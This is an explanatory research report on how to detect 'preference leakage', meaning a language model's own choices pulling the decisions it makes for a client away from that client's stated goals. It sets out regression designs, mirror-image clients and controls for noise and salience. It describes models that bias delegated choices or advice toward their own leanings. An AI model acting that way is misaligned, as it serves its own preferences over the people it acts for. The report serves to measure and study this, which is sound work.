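# Telling a language model's own preferences from its mistakes when it chooses for someone else

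## What the method compares and why

People and companies increasingly let language models make decisions for them, such as which product to buy, how to divide a budget, or which offer to take. A model that chooses for someone else will sometimes choose wrongly by that person's own standards. Some of these mistakes may come from incompetence, while others may lean toward what the model picks when nobody has told it what to want. "Preference leakage" here means that lean. To look for it, an experimenter gives the model a client with fully specified goals, works out the best choice, and records how far the model misses it. The experimenter then checks whether the misses lean toward the model's own choices among the same kinds of options. No single study seems to have run the whole comparison, although economists and AI researchers have built many of its parts.

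Suppose a model must split 100 dollars between two goods, each costing a dollar a unit, for a client whose satisfaction is x^0.8 · y^0.2, where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. The exponents in this formula give the best budget shares, so the client should get 80 dollars' worth of the first good and 20 of the second. The model answers 78/22. Asked separately to split the same sum with no client or goal, it answers 60/40.

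The client is the principal, the person or agent on whose behalf the model chooses. The formula is the induced utility, a goal or scoring rule that the experimenter assigns so as to know the right choice in advance. The delegation error is the difference between what the model chose for the principal and what the induced utility makes best, here two dollars too few on the first good. The 60/40 split is the unprompted choice: what the model chooses among the same kinds of options when nobody has assigned it a goal. ("Unprompted" is a little loose, since a model needs some prompt to answer at all. What is missing is the goal.)

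The answer moved two dollars toward 60/40, a tenth of the distance. Preference leakage is a pull toward the model's unprompted choice *that other causes do not explain*. This move alone does not show leakage, because plenty of other causes could explain it.

### Five explanations for two dollars

The model may have miscalculated. By the client's formula, 78/22 is worse than 80/20 by only about a tenth of one percent, so a rough method could easily stop at 78/22. The model may also have misread the client. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a theoretical paper on taxing people whose AI agents act for them, makes the general point that an agent with no competing objective can still depart from a person's own choice by misrepresenting that person's preferences or constraints. Such misreadings are common. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that frontier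 models systematically fail to distinguish cases where a user's stated preferences settle what to do from cases where they leave it open.

Answers also contain noise, because models usually draw them partly at random. The same prompt might give 78 on one run and 81 on the next. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and repeated each offer 50 times. They then estimated the guaranteed amount that each model valued the same as the gamble. That amount had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and under 0.04 for three models from other companies. An error too small to be informative for one model might therefore be quite informative for another.

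Salience covers anything that makes an option stand out regardless of its value, such as its place in a list. In the same experiment, swapping the order of the two options changed the figure for Opus 5 by 0.95 tokens, about a twentieth of the gamble's range, but didn't change the figures for the other three models. By comparison, the client's missing two dollars are a fiftieth of the budget. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose among investments. They found that list position could change the value a model attached to an option, as could adding a third option that was plainly worse. These effects changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent, so salience could matter in the present example, where 78/22 and 80/20 are almost equally good.

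The model might also be guessing what clients in general want. If it expects a typical client to want roughly 60/40, it may hedge toward that split even when given a formula. Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that a shopping agent given only a confidential budget falls back on the behavior of a generic shopper. This typical-user prior is probably the most troublesome rival explanation, because it may also shape the model's unprompted choice. A model that splits money 60/40 unprompted could be reporting what it thinks most people would like.

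Finally, the model's own preference may have influenced the answer, and there is some evidence for this possibility. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had favored when asked separately. The study includes a delegated task and a measure of the models' preferences, but the task has no best activity for the user, and the preferences came from asking models what they liked rather than observing what they chose.

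All five explanations predict 78/22 about equally well, so seeing that answer barely changes their relative odds. Seeing it a hundred times would rule out noise but otherwise help little, because uncertain choosers also tend to drift toward the middle of a scale, and moving from 80 to 78 is a move toward both an even split and 60/40. A client whose best split is 55/45 would be more useful, because a drift toward the middle would lower the first number and a pull toward 60/40 would raise it. The method therefore needs many principals with different goals, and a regression with controls to separate the possible causes of the model's errors.

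### Assigned values and homegrown values

Economists have long assigned people goals in order to know which answers are right. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) set out this method as induced value theory. Testing a theory of markets requires knowing what buyers and sellers want, which nobody can observe directly. The experimenter therefore gives a subject a worthless token and promises to redeem it for, say, three dollars. The experimenter then knows that the token is worth three dollars to the subject.

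The promise works only under certain conditions, which Smith called monotonicity, salience and dominance, as listed in *Experimental methods* (Gneezy, 2026), a critical review of the field's rules. Monotonicity means that subjects want more of the reward. Salience, in a different sense from the one above, means that the reward depends on what they do. Dominance means that the reward outweighs whatever else they care about in the task.

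Dominance is the doubtful condition, because subjects arrive with motives of their own. Gneezy argues that the standard theory largely ignores how these motives interact with the assigned reward. In the ultimatum game, for instance, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject unfair offers, even though they lose money by doing so. Values that subjects bring with them, formed without a researcher's direct interference, are usually called "homegrown". They contaminate a market experiment, but in the comparison described here the experimenter hopes to detect them by looking for departures from the right answer, which is known because the utility is induced.

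The device is weaker in one respect with language models than with people. An experimenter can't really pay a model, so the induced utility is only a description in the prompt. Smith considered a similar setup, in which subjects only imagine earning a profit, and Gneezy quotes his judgment that such values would be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated by transactions costs". Developers train models to follow instructions, which may make up for the lack of payment. If it doesn't, every kind of error should grow, and a large delegation error would be no better evidence of leakage than a small one.

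Research with people also suggests that mistakes may affect the preferences being measured. Cerroni, Watson and Macdiarmid (2019), in *Consumers' rationality and home-grown values for healthy and environmentally sustainable food*, tested the same 128 people in Aberdeen with both assigned values and their own. The participants first bought tokens with assigned values of £1 to £5, then real frozen lasagnes that differed in healthiness and carbon footprint. About half of them bid in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, which makes it best to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. The rest chose from menus with posted prices. In the auctions, people who made mistakes with the tokens also put higher values on the lasagnes. This link was weaker with menus.

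It is hard to see how liking lasagne would distort a bid for a token. It seems more likely that whatever distorted the bid also made the taste for lasagne look stronger than it was. A quirk in how a model answers could likewise affect both the choices it makes for someone else and its unprompted choices. The two would then correlate even if the model's own preferences had no influence on what it chose for the other person.

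### Preference as a disposition to choose

Revealed preference, an idea the economist Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s, treats choices as the evidence for what someone wants. If a shopper takes apples when she could equally have afforded pears, she has revealed a preference for apples, whatever she says about pears. This inference assumes some consistency in her choices, which economists can test by comparing choices made under different budgets. It also assumes that she didn't take the apples by mistake. Without an induced utility to check her choices against, an observer can't distinguish a regular mistake from a preference.

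Looking inside a language model does not separate its preferences from its mistakes. To produce a word, the model gives each candidate i a score u_i and draws one with probability proportional to exp(u_i/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster point out that this is mathematically the same as a standard model of human choice, in which each option has a fixed appeal plus a random shock. They therefore treat the scores as the model's utilities, and read the scores directly when the model's internals are open. This removes the noise from the draw, but a miscalculation or a habit of answering "A" raises a score just as a preference would.

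"Preference" here means only a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way in a study of 20 models, which had to carry out the tasks they chose as well as name them. A model can have preferences in this sense whether or not it feels or enjoys anything. But if rewording the question turns the 60/40 split into 35/65, the model has no preference between the options that could leak into its choices for someone else.

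Revealed preference is also useful in delegation, because a person can show an agent some past choices instead of describing what she wants. In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of participants conveyed their preferences to an AI agent at least as well by showing as by stating. Participants were poor judges of which worked better for them. When the two resulting agents differed in accuracy, 56% of people delegated to the better one, which is not distinguishable from guessing. With real clients, then, a bad choice may begin with the client's own account of what she wants, and using an invented principal with a written formula avoids this problem.

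### Other things called leakage

Two other literatures use "preference leakage" in different senses. Alavi and Nozari use it for a privacy problem. Their buyer agents shopped for headphones on behalf of consumers willing to pay between $50 and $500, and another model then estimated each consumer's limit from the agent's conversation with the seller. When the agent had a verbal description of the consumer, the estimate rose by about a dollar for each extra dollar the consumer was truly willing to pay. When the agent had a confidential number instead, the estimate rose by 21 cents. Their agents leak the client's preference because they represent the client faithfully, whereas this report uses the term for a model's own preference making it represent the client less faithfully.

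The title of *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) refers to a contamination of test scores. Developers often train a student model on text written by another model, then have a model grade the student. The grader may overrate the student for having picked up familiar habits of style if the grader is the same model as the writer, if one descends from the other, or if both belong to the same family. Li and colleagues found this for most of the pairs they tested, though hardly at all between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Their tests don't involve a client whose best choice is known.

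The most similar idea is what Betley and colleagues call "value leakage", which occurs when a model's values influence its answer against the user's explicit or implied wishes. They reserve "values" for preferences that reflect some general principle, such as wanting good outcomes for the world, while this method also counts preferences with no principle behind them, such as an inclination to split money 60/40. In several of their tests, they infer the model's values from the same biased answers that the values are meant to explain. They also note that an unbiased answer is ambiguous, since the model may have kept its values out of it or may not have cared either way. Measuring the unprompted choice separately helps with both problems.

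### What depends on the answer

The most practical reason to separate preferences from mistakes is to decide whether to trust the delegate. Across a thousand clients like the one above, random two-dollar errors would mostly cancel, but a consistent two-dollar bias toward one good would move 2,000 dollars to it from the other. Buchanan and Foster make the related point that when many delegated choices are made in the same market, a model's default attitude to risk starts to affect how resources are allocated.

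Better models may not fix this. Their arithmetic should improve, but Wang and colleagues found that preferences grew stronger and more coherent as models became more capable. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models mostly pick the gamble with the higher average payoff, though Opus 5 was an exception. Choosing by average payoff would leave less room for a model's own preferences to affect what it chooses for someone else, at least when the task reduces to numbers.

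A second question is whether models have preferences at all, even in the thin behavioral sense. If the inclination a model shows when choosing for itself also appears when it is pursuing a different goal, it is harder for a skeptic to argue that the first choice was only an artifact of asking. The absence of such leakage wouldn't show that a model has no preferences, because a model with strong preferences might be disciplined enough to keep them out of its work.

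The method bears less directly on welfare. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) start from the view, supported by many theories of welfare, that a being tends to do better when more of its preferences are satisfied. They compared what models said they liked with what they did in a virtual environment, reasoning that agreement between independent measures makes each more credible. Leakage could in principle be another such measure, one that does not rely on a model's reports about itself. But their argument concerns how to measure a model's welfare if it has any, and a pull of two dollars toward 60/40 cannot establish that it does.

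## The comparison as a calculation, with controls for noise, salience and typical users

The experimenter separates the five possible causes of an error by writing each as a term in an equation and estimating its strength across many clients and pairs of goods.

Call each pair of goods an item, i, and each client a principal, k. Every quantity is a number of dollars, out of 100, that go to the first good:

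- *t* is the best choice for principal k on item i.
- *d* is the delegated choice, the amount the model actually spends for that principal.
- *o* is the model's unprompted choice for the item.
- *n* is the typical-user prior, the split that the model expects an average user to want.
- *c* is the centre of the scale, here 50.

The delegation error is d − t, and the equation divides it up:

d − t = λ(o − t) + β(n − t) + κ(c − t) + salience + noise

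In the first term, o − t is the distance from the client's best choice to the model's own choice. The leak coefficient λ is the share of that distance by which the answer moves. In the running example the distance is 60 − 80 = −20 and the error is −2, so λ would be 0.1 if nothing else were at work. If λ were 1, the model would buy what it would have bought anyway, whoever the client was. The coefficients β and κ are the corresponding shares for the typical user and for the centre. Salience and noise are simply added on, in dollars. Moving t to the right-hand side gives an equivalent form:

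d = (1 − λ − β − κ)t + λo + βn + κc + salience + noise

So the delegated choice is a weighted average of four splits, plus disturbances, and a perfect agent puts all the weight on t.

The equation assumes that there is an o to measure. There seems to be one in economic tasks. Buchanan and Foster found that when an instruction did not specify the trade-off between risk and return, every model showed its own systematic attitude to risk.

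A chooser with no tastes at all can still show the pull toward the centre. *Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) found that when people are unsure which decision is best for them, their average choice drifts toward an intermediate option. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 31 experiments with 8,200 participants. In one experiment, people divided a budget between two goods for a hypothetical consumer with a stated utility function, much as the model does here. In the tasks with known right answers, people's choices changed less than they should have when the problem changed, and a tenfold increase in pay made no meaningful difference.

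Enke and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person has only a noisy estimate of the best decision. She combines it with a default, the choice she would have made before seeing the details. The noisier the estimate, the more weight the default gets. If the variance of the noise is a ninth of the variance of her prior expectations, the default gets a weight of one-tenth, which would be a κ of 0.1 if the default were the centre. (They write λ for the weight on the *best* choice, so their λ is not the leak coefficient.)

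Language models' answers can also lean toward the centre of the range, as people's do. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave nine models tasks such as estimating the ratio between the lengths of two lines, and Llama-4 Maverick's answers showed this pull. Very accurate models can show little of it, because their answers stay close to the true values. Ma and colleagues also note that the same straight line fits a pull toward any fixed anchor, so an experimenter who sees answers responding too weakly to t can't tell from that alone what they are being pulled toward.

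### Why a plain correlation misleads

A positive correlation between the errors d − t and the differences o − t across many clients would mean that the errors point toward the model's own choice, but it would not establish a leak. Because t appears in both quantities, shrinkage to the centre can produce the correlation without one.

Suppose λ is zero, κ is 0.1 and the model's own choice is 60. A client whose best choice is 80 gets 77, and a client whose best choice is 20 gets 23. The errors are −3 and +3, and the distances to the model's own choice are −20 and +40. A line through these two points has a slope of 6/60, or 0.1, which is the same slope that a leak coefficient of 0.1 would produce. Adding clients with other goals would not help, because the error and the distance both fall in a straight line as t rises, so without noise they are perfectly correlated.

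Medical researchers have met this problem when relating a change to its starting point. *Recovery after stroke* gives a formula for the correlation between a first score and the later change in it. The correlation tends to −1 when the second score varies much less than the first, regardless of how the patients recovered. If the two scores are unrelated and equally variable, the correlation is −0.71, and *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* recommends treating that figure, instead of zero, as no effect. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported the largest drops in the patients with the highest initial pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. But the link disappeared under apparently more suitable analyses.

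An induced utility removes part of the difficulty because the experimenter knows t exactly, whereas a first blood-pressure reading contains measurement error. If delegated choices followed t dollar for dollar, apart from random noise, having t on both sides would do no harm. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) similarly distinguishes the arithmetic of calculating a change from errors in measuring the world. But shrinkage comes from how the model answers, so knowing t exactly doesn't remove it.

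The weighted-average form is better, with d on the left and t, o and n as separate predictors on the right. The coefficient on o then estimates λ directly. This requires items with different values of o, because o is constant within a single item and a regression can't separate its effect from the intercept.

### Mirror-image principals

The experimenter can remove t altogether by pairing clients with opposite goals. Give one client the utility x^0.8 · y^0.2 and another x^0.2 · y^0.8, so that their best choices are 80 and 20. These average 50, the centre of the scale. If she averages the two errors, the shrinkage term cancels and the rest is

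mean error = λ(o − 50) + β(n − 50) + salience + noise

With o = 60, different causes then produce these answers:

| What affects the answers | Client wanting 80 | Client wanting 20 | Errors | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of 0.1 toward 60 | 78 | 24 | −2, +4 | +1 |
| Shrinkage of 0.1 toward 50 | 77 | 23 | −3, +3 | 0 |
| Both of these | 75 | 27 | −5, +7 | +1 |
| Shrinkage of 0.1, plus a dollar for the good listed first | 78 | 24 | −2, +4 | +1 |
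| Pull of 0.1 toward a typical user at 60 | 78 | 24 | −2, +4 | +1 |

A leak alone and shrinkage alone both leave the two answers 54 dollars apart instead of 60, but only the leak shifts their mean. It moves the answer for the client wanting 20 twice as much as the answer for the client wanting 80, because 20 is twice as far from 60. With many items, the experimenter can plot each pair's mean error against o − 50, and the slope is λ as long as salience and the typical user play no part. Items on which the model would split the money evenly don't help here, because their expected mean error is zero with or without a leak.

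The cancellation depends on the centre being 50. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, models saw their earlier trials in the same conversation, and the centre was the middle of the range of cases. A delegate that has just served ten clients wanting 70 or more might drift toward 75, which would give a positive mean error even with no leak. Starting a new conversation for each client avoids this.

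The closest existing version of the calculation concerns opinions. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. Each model first had to choose six times between two opposing answers to each question, which established its side. Then, in fresh conversations, it replied to a request favoring one side and to a request favoring the other. Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the replying model's own side. The average of the two replies' scores, which Pradhan and colleagues call "own influence", corresponds to the mean error above. Half the difference between those scores measures how far the replies follow the request.

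When asked to argue for a stated side, the models scored 3.87 out of 4 for following the request, and their own influence was near zero. When users described their own decision and asked for help, the replies followed the user's leaning less, and some models' own influence was substantial.

Arguing for a stated side is the study's closest match to an induced utility, because the right answer is the strongest case for that side. But the scale leaves hardly any room for the model's own preferences to show. The absolute values of the two measures can't add up to more than 4, so average own influence could not have exceeded 0.13. If both essays get top marks, the scores can't show that one was slightly better. The requests for advice leave plenty of room, but they have no known best answer. None of the study's four ways of posing a question has the model say what most people would choose.

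Mirror-image principals also don't show why a model leans toward its own choice. The default in the account by Enke and colleagues could be o instead of the centre. A model that can't work out what the exponents imply might fall back on the split it would make for itself, and this incompetence would make λ positive. The error would still be "leakage", since it leans toward the model's own choice, but better arithmetic would fix it.

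One check is to include clients whose problem is trivial, such as one who values only the first good and should get all 100 dollars' worth of it. Enke and colleagues found that the typical participant reported no uncertainty in most of these simple cases. If a model still gives this client 96, confusion is unlikely to be the reason, but noise could be, because any error at 100 has to be downward. The mirror-image client, who should get 0, again helps separate noise from a leak. Noise should pull both amounts inward by a similar distance, whereas a leak of 0.1 toward 60 would give 96 and 6.

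### Repetition, order, labels and wording

Noise is the simplest to control for. A single sampled answer can misrepresent the model. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model with an equipment log in its context sometimes gave a false answer about the log even though it had assigned more probability to the true one, because random sampling had picked the less likely answer.

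Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of 3 dollars, one answer for each of two mirror-image clients isn't enough to detect a mean error of 1 dollar, but a hundred answers for each bring the standard error down to about 0.2 dollars. The comparison also needs different pairs of goods, because even ten thousand answers about one pair are evidence only about that pair.

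Salience is harder to remove, because repeating the questions makes its effect look more reliable. The fourth row of the table combines shrinkage with a one-dollar bonus for the good listed first, and it gives the same answers as a leak. If the other good is listed first, a leak would still give errors of −2 and +4, but the errors from shrinkage and the bonus become −4 and +2. Averaging these over both orders brings the mean error back to zero.

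Swapping the order is not enough on its own, as Satla and Nagaraj (2026) found in *Labels, Sources and Routes*. They asked models to pick one of four meaningless labels (ZK, MP, RV and QT) in changing orders. A version of Cohere's Command model picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it stood in the list. Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50, whatever its label. Order swaps would cancel out Grok 3's bias toward the first option but not Command's bias toward RV. The experimenter therefore needs to vary order and labels independently, which makes four versions of every two-good item.

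Models also favor certain numbers. When Satla and Nagaraj asked for a random integer from 1 to 10, 38 of 43 model versions answered 7 most often. A similar tendency to answer 70 would pull the first good's share toward 70 in both the delegated and the unprompted split. If half the prompts ask how much to spend on the *second* good instead, the same tendency would pull the first good's share toward 30 in those prompts.

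How much these precautions matter depends on the model. Satla and Nagaraj compared the effect of changing how a prompt is presented with the effect of repeating it exactly, which is a good baseline for noise. GPT-4o scored 39 out of 50 on reasoning questions both before and after they relabeled the options, but 11 of its answers changed, compared with four when they repeated the original prompt. Among 18 model versions set to a temperature of zero, reordering changed about eight more answers per hundred than repetition did. Among 13 other versions, with the temperature left unspecified, the difference was about half an answer per hundred.

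The delegated and unprompted arms of the experiment should also differ in wording. If both prompts ask for "a sensible mix", that phrase could push both answers toward the same split, and the errors would then lean toward the model's apparent preference. The arms should also run in separate conversations, because a model with its earlier answer in context may repeat it. Betley and colleagues did both in their study of random tie-breaks, using five wordings of each question. However, new wording can change the choice itself, and if o varies as much between wordings as between items, it is useless as a predictor.

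When goods have familiar names, a model may give extra weight to things like price and variety, even though a utility function already settles how much they should count. The budget task in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is about milk and juice, and it lists the lower price of milk and the benefits of variety among the considerations.

Calling the goods A and B, while keeping the prices and formula the same, removes the associations of their names. If the errors stay the same, a taste for milk can't be causing them. If the errors disappear, something associated with the names caused them, but it could be the model's own taste, a belief about other people's tastes, or a belief about what households need. Neutral names are therefore useful for comparison, but an experiment that used only A and B would probably fail, because the model may have no preference between them.

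### What a typical user would want

The last row of the table is the hardest to handle. If the model expects a typical user to want 60 and would also choose 60 itself, the two terms of the equation merge into (λ + β)(60 − t), and the data determine only the sum of λ and β. A leak of 0.1, a typical-user pull of 0.1, or 0.05 of each all give 78 and 24. More clients and more repetitions won't separate the two. Theorists have studied more general forms of this problem.

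In a separate arm of the experiment, experimenters can ask the model what a typical user would want and use the answer as n. But the model may rely on its own preference when it answers, as people often do when they guess what others like. In that case n partly reflects o, and controlling for n removes some of the leak along with the typical-user prior.

Betley and colleagues worried that models' scores for leisure activities might reflect what the models thought best for the user, so they also collected scores for user welfare. The models' stated preferences usually explained their choices better than the welfare scores did. For example, some controversial activities had a high welfare score but a low preference score, and the models seldom picked them. But the two sets of scores were so highly correlated that Betley and colleagues could not rule out user welfare as the explanation.

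Another approach is to vary who benefits from the unprompted choice. In *Social Priors* (2026), models pick one of two tasks and then carry it out, and every pair appears in both orders. The same task may be something a user needs, something the model does for its own interest, or something nobody will read. If a model's choice stays the same when no user is involved, it is less likely to come from a guess about users. It still could, because the model may have learned a habit from serving users and kept it when there are none.

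The most informative items are those on which o and n differ. Suppose the model would spend 60 on the first good but expects a typical user to spend 40. A leak of 0.1 still gives the mirror-image clients a mean error of +1, while a typical-user pull of 0.1 gives them a mean error of −1. Without such items, the regression becomes very imprecise. If o and n correlate at 0.9 across items, the variance of the estimated leak is about five times what it would be if they were uncorrelated.

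A search for these items will also pick up some whose two measurements differ only by chance. The experimenter should therefore take both measurements again after choosing the items, and use only the new figures.

A different model's unprompted choice can serve as a further check. Research on whether models overrate their own writing when they act as judges suggests why this is useful. Judges make more mistakes on hard questions, and some of those mistakes happen to favor their own answers. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on such questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model of similar ability,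 and counts only the excess as self-preference.

An equivalent test here replaces o in the regression with the unprompted choice of a comparable model. If the delegate's errors lean as much toward the other model's choices as toward its own, there is little reason to attribute them to the delegate's own preferences. But the test can miss real leakage when the two models have learned the same preferences from similar training data.

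### When the measurements are unreliable

The experimenter has only estimates of o and n, which the calculation has so far treated as known. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measurement that reflects real differences between items. If the model's true unprompted choices have a standard deviation of 10 dollars across items, and each measurement adds an independent error with the same standard deviation, the reliability is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. The estimated slope is then half the true one, so a leak of 0.1 looks like 0.05. Statisticians call this attenuation. *The Same Problem by Different Names* (2026) argues that attenuation, regression dilution and regression to the mean are names from different fields for the same effect of measurement error.

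Averaging four independent measurements of o would raise its reliability to 0.8. Alternatively, the experimenter can elicit o in two different ways, giving o₁ and o₂, and use o₂ as an instrument for o₁. The ordinary slope is the covariance of o₁ with the mean errors divided by the variance of o₁, which measurement error inflates. The corrected slope is the covariance of o₂ with the mean errors divided by the covariance of o₁ and o₂. With the numbers above, the ordinary slope is 10/200, or 0.05, and the corrected slope is 10/100, or 0.1. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) finds that conventional inference with such instruments should cause little trouble if reliability is reasonably high.

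The correction works only if the second measurement is related to the true preference and unrelated to the errors in the first. The second condition is doubtful when both measurements come from the same model. If half of each measurement's error variance comes from a quirk that the two share, the covariance of o₁ and o₂ rises to 150 and the corrected slope is only 0.067. A quirk that also affects the delegated choices is a worse problem, because it can produce a leak coefficient where there is no leak.

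*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that when models rated another model's behavior, their ratings agreed with what that model said about itself, but human ratings of the same behavior did not. Reversing the order of presentation and pooling several judges do not remove biases that models share. Two elicitations that differ only in wording are a weak pair because they can share errors too. A budget split and a series of choices between single items would probably share less error.

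Measuring n unreliably can make a leak appear where there is none, whereas measuring o unreliably makes a real leak look smaller. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. In their simulated data for 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brings the correlation to about zero, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, only lowers it to 0.33. The false link remained after this weaker control in 92% of 10,000 simulations.

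The typical-user prior corresponds to the temperature here. Suppose there is no leak, β is 0.1, and o and n are equally variable across items and correlate at 0.8. The experimenter measures o perfectly and n with a reliability of 0.5. Her regression then gives a leak coefficient of about 0.06 and a typical-user coefficient of about 0.03. She would wrongly attribute most of the effect to a leak, because the accurate measurement of o predicts the true n better than the noisy measurement of n does.

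More data make this worse, because the estimate converges more tightly on 0.06. Westfall and Yarkoni found that false positives become more common as samples grow and typically peak when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. They recommend structural equation models, which represent the measurement error explicitly. Here, that means eliciting n in several ways and as carefully as o.

### Results that would count against leakage

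The clearest evidence against leakage would come from items on which the model's own choice is stable and far from the middle. If the model would put 90 dollars on the first good when choosing for itself, a leak of λ = 0.1 predicts a mean error of +4 dollars for the mirror-image clients. If the observed means stayed within 0.2 dollars of zero over many such items, after the controls for order and typical users, λ could hardly be larger than 0.005. No experiment can show that the leak is exactly zero, so the experimenter should decide in advance what size of leak is too small to matter.

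The same result would mean much less for a model without strong preferences. Pradhan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B behaved almost identically when advising on public policy, each reaching no verdict in about 88% of replies. When forced to choose a side, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the questions and Sonnet on 4%. Muse's result is evidence that a model can keep its preferences out of its advice. Sonnet's is weaker evidence because on most questions it had little preference to keep out.

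A positive slope would also count against leakage if it disappeared once each item appeared in both orders, or if it were just as steep when another model's choices replaced the delegate's own. The same would be true if the mean error were negative on items where the model would choose 60 and expects users to want 40, because that would suggest the errors come from its expectations about typical users.

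A negative λ would mean that the delegate leans away from its own choice, perhaps to compensate for it. The model's preference would still skew what it chooses for the client, but in the opposite direction. Pradhan and colleagues allow for this case, which they call self-negation, and found no model that did it on public policy.

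## What choice data can identify in principle

The equation for the delegation error allows only a few kinds of mistake, such as a drift toward the centre. Without some such restriction, even unlimited data could not separate a model's preferences from its mistakes, because more than one combination of the two would fit the data. Theorists call this a failure of identification.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a strong version of this point. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine estimates a person's goals from her behavior. They describe the person with a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behavior and includes all her reasoning, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behavior, and for any behavior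 and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is to take a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior in question.

Suppose a model chooses a 78/22 split for the client whose best split is 80/20. It may share the client's goal but calculate roughly, or it may want exactly 78/22 and calculate perfectly. It may even want to serve the client as badly as possible but choose very badly for that goal. Watching it serve more clients wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each goal can be paired with a planner (a way of turning goals into choices) that fits whatever the model does next. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem remains even when the observer knows exactly how the person would act in every situation.

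Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the sabotage story. "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function. Some absurd explanations are very simple by this measure. One combines the planner that ignores its goal with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the highest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else. Both need little more than a description of the behavior, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. Any explanation can also be turned into a sabotage story by flipping the sign of the reward function and having the planner flip it back. This adds very little to the program, but it changes a wish to help the client into a wish to harm her.

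These results hold only for "reasonable" programming languages, since anyone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are *longer* than the absurd ones rests on informal argument. A sensible account of human error would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even without that claim, the sign flip means that the observer needs extra assumptions about the planner or the goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and behavior alone cannot supply them.

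This problem applies to the delegation error, where the experimenter wants to know why the model chose wrongly, but not to the unprompted choice. "Preference" here means only a stable disposition to choose, whatever mix of goals and habits produced it.

### Learning the mistakes from known goals

One useful assumption is that the observer knows the goal in some tasks. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, illustrate this with a gambler who has just seen a coin come up heads three times. She prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The second bet is better if the coin is fair, and she presumably values a dollar equally after heads and after tails, so she must think that tails is due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

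Now the prizes are fruit. After three heads, she prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, and must like oranges more. We can infer this taste from her choice only because we know her mistake. Kőszegi and Rabin add that a perfectly rational person who enjoyed betting on tails after three heads would choose the same way. The inference therefore depends on the assumption about money.

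*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar approach in simulation. Agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents had biases, such as being short-sighted or overconfident about where a move would take them. A neural network first used 7,000 examples that included an agent's goals to learn how that agent planned. It then used the learned planner to infer the agent's goals in 1,000 other examples. Acting on the inferred goals earned 89.5% of the greatest possible reward, averaged over the agents, compared with 67% when the network assumed perfect planning. The gap was widest for agents whose moves were partly random. For an agent with no bias besides this randomness, the figures were 91% and 8.5%.

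Another version had no known goals and learned the planner and the goals together from scratch. The goals it inferred earned only 2.6% of the possible reward. But when the walls moved and the goals stayed the same, it predicted a perfect planner's moves with 72% accuracy, compared with 62% for the version with known goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes this less surprising, since a wrong goal can predict behavior well when paired with a matching planner. Starting from a nearly perfect planner also helped. A version that did this without known goals earned 86% of the possible reward.

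The version with known goals works only if an agent plans the same way in both sets of examples. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably use different rules of thumb in different kinds of task, and so have different biases.

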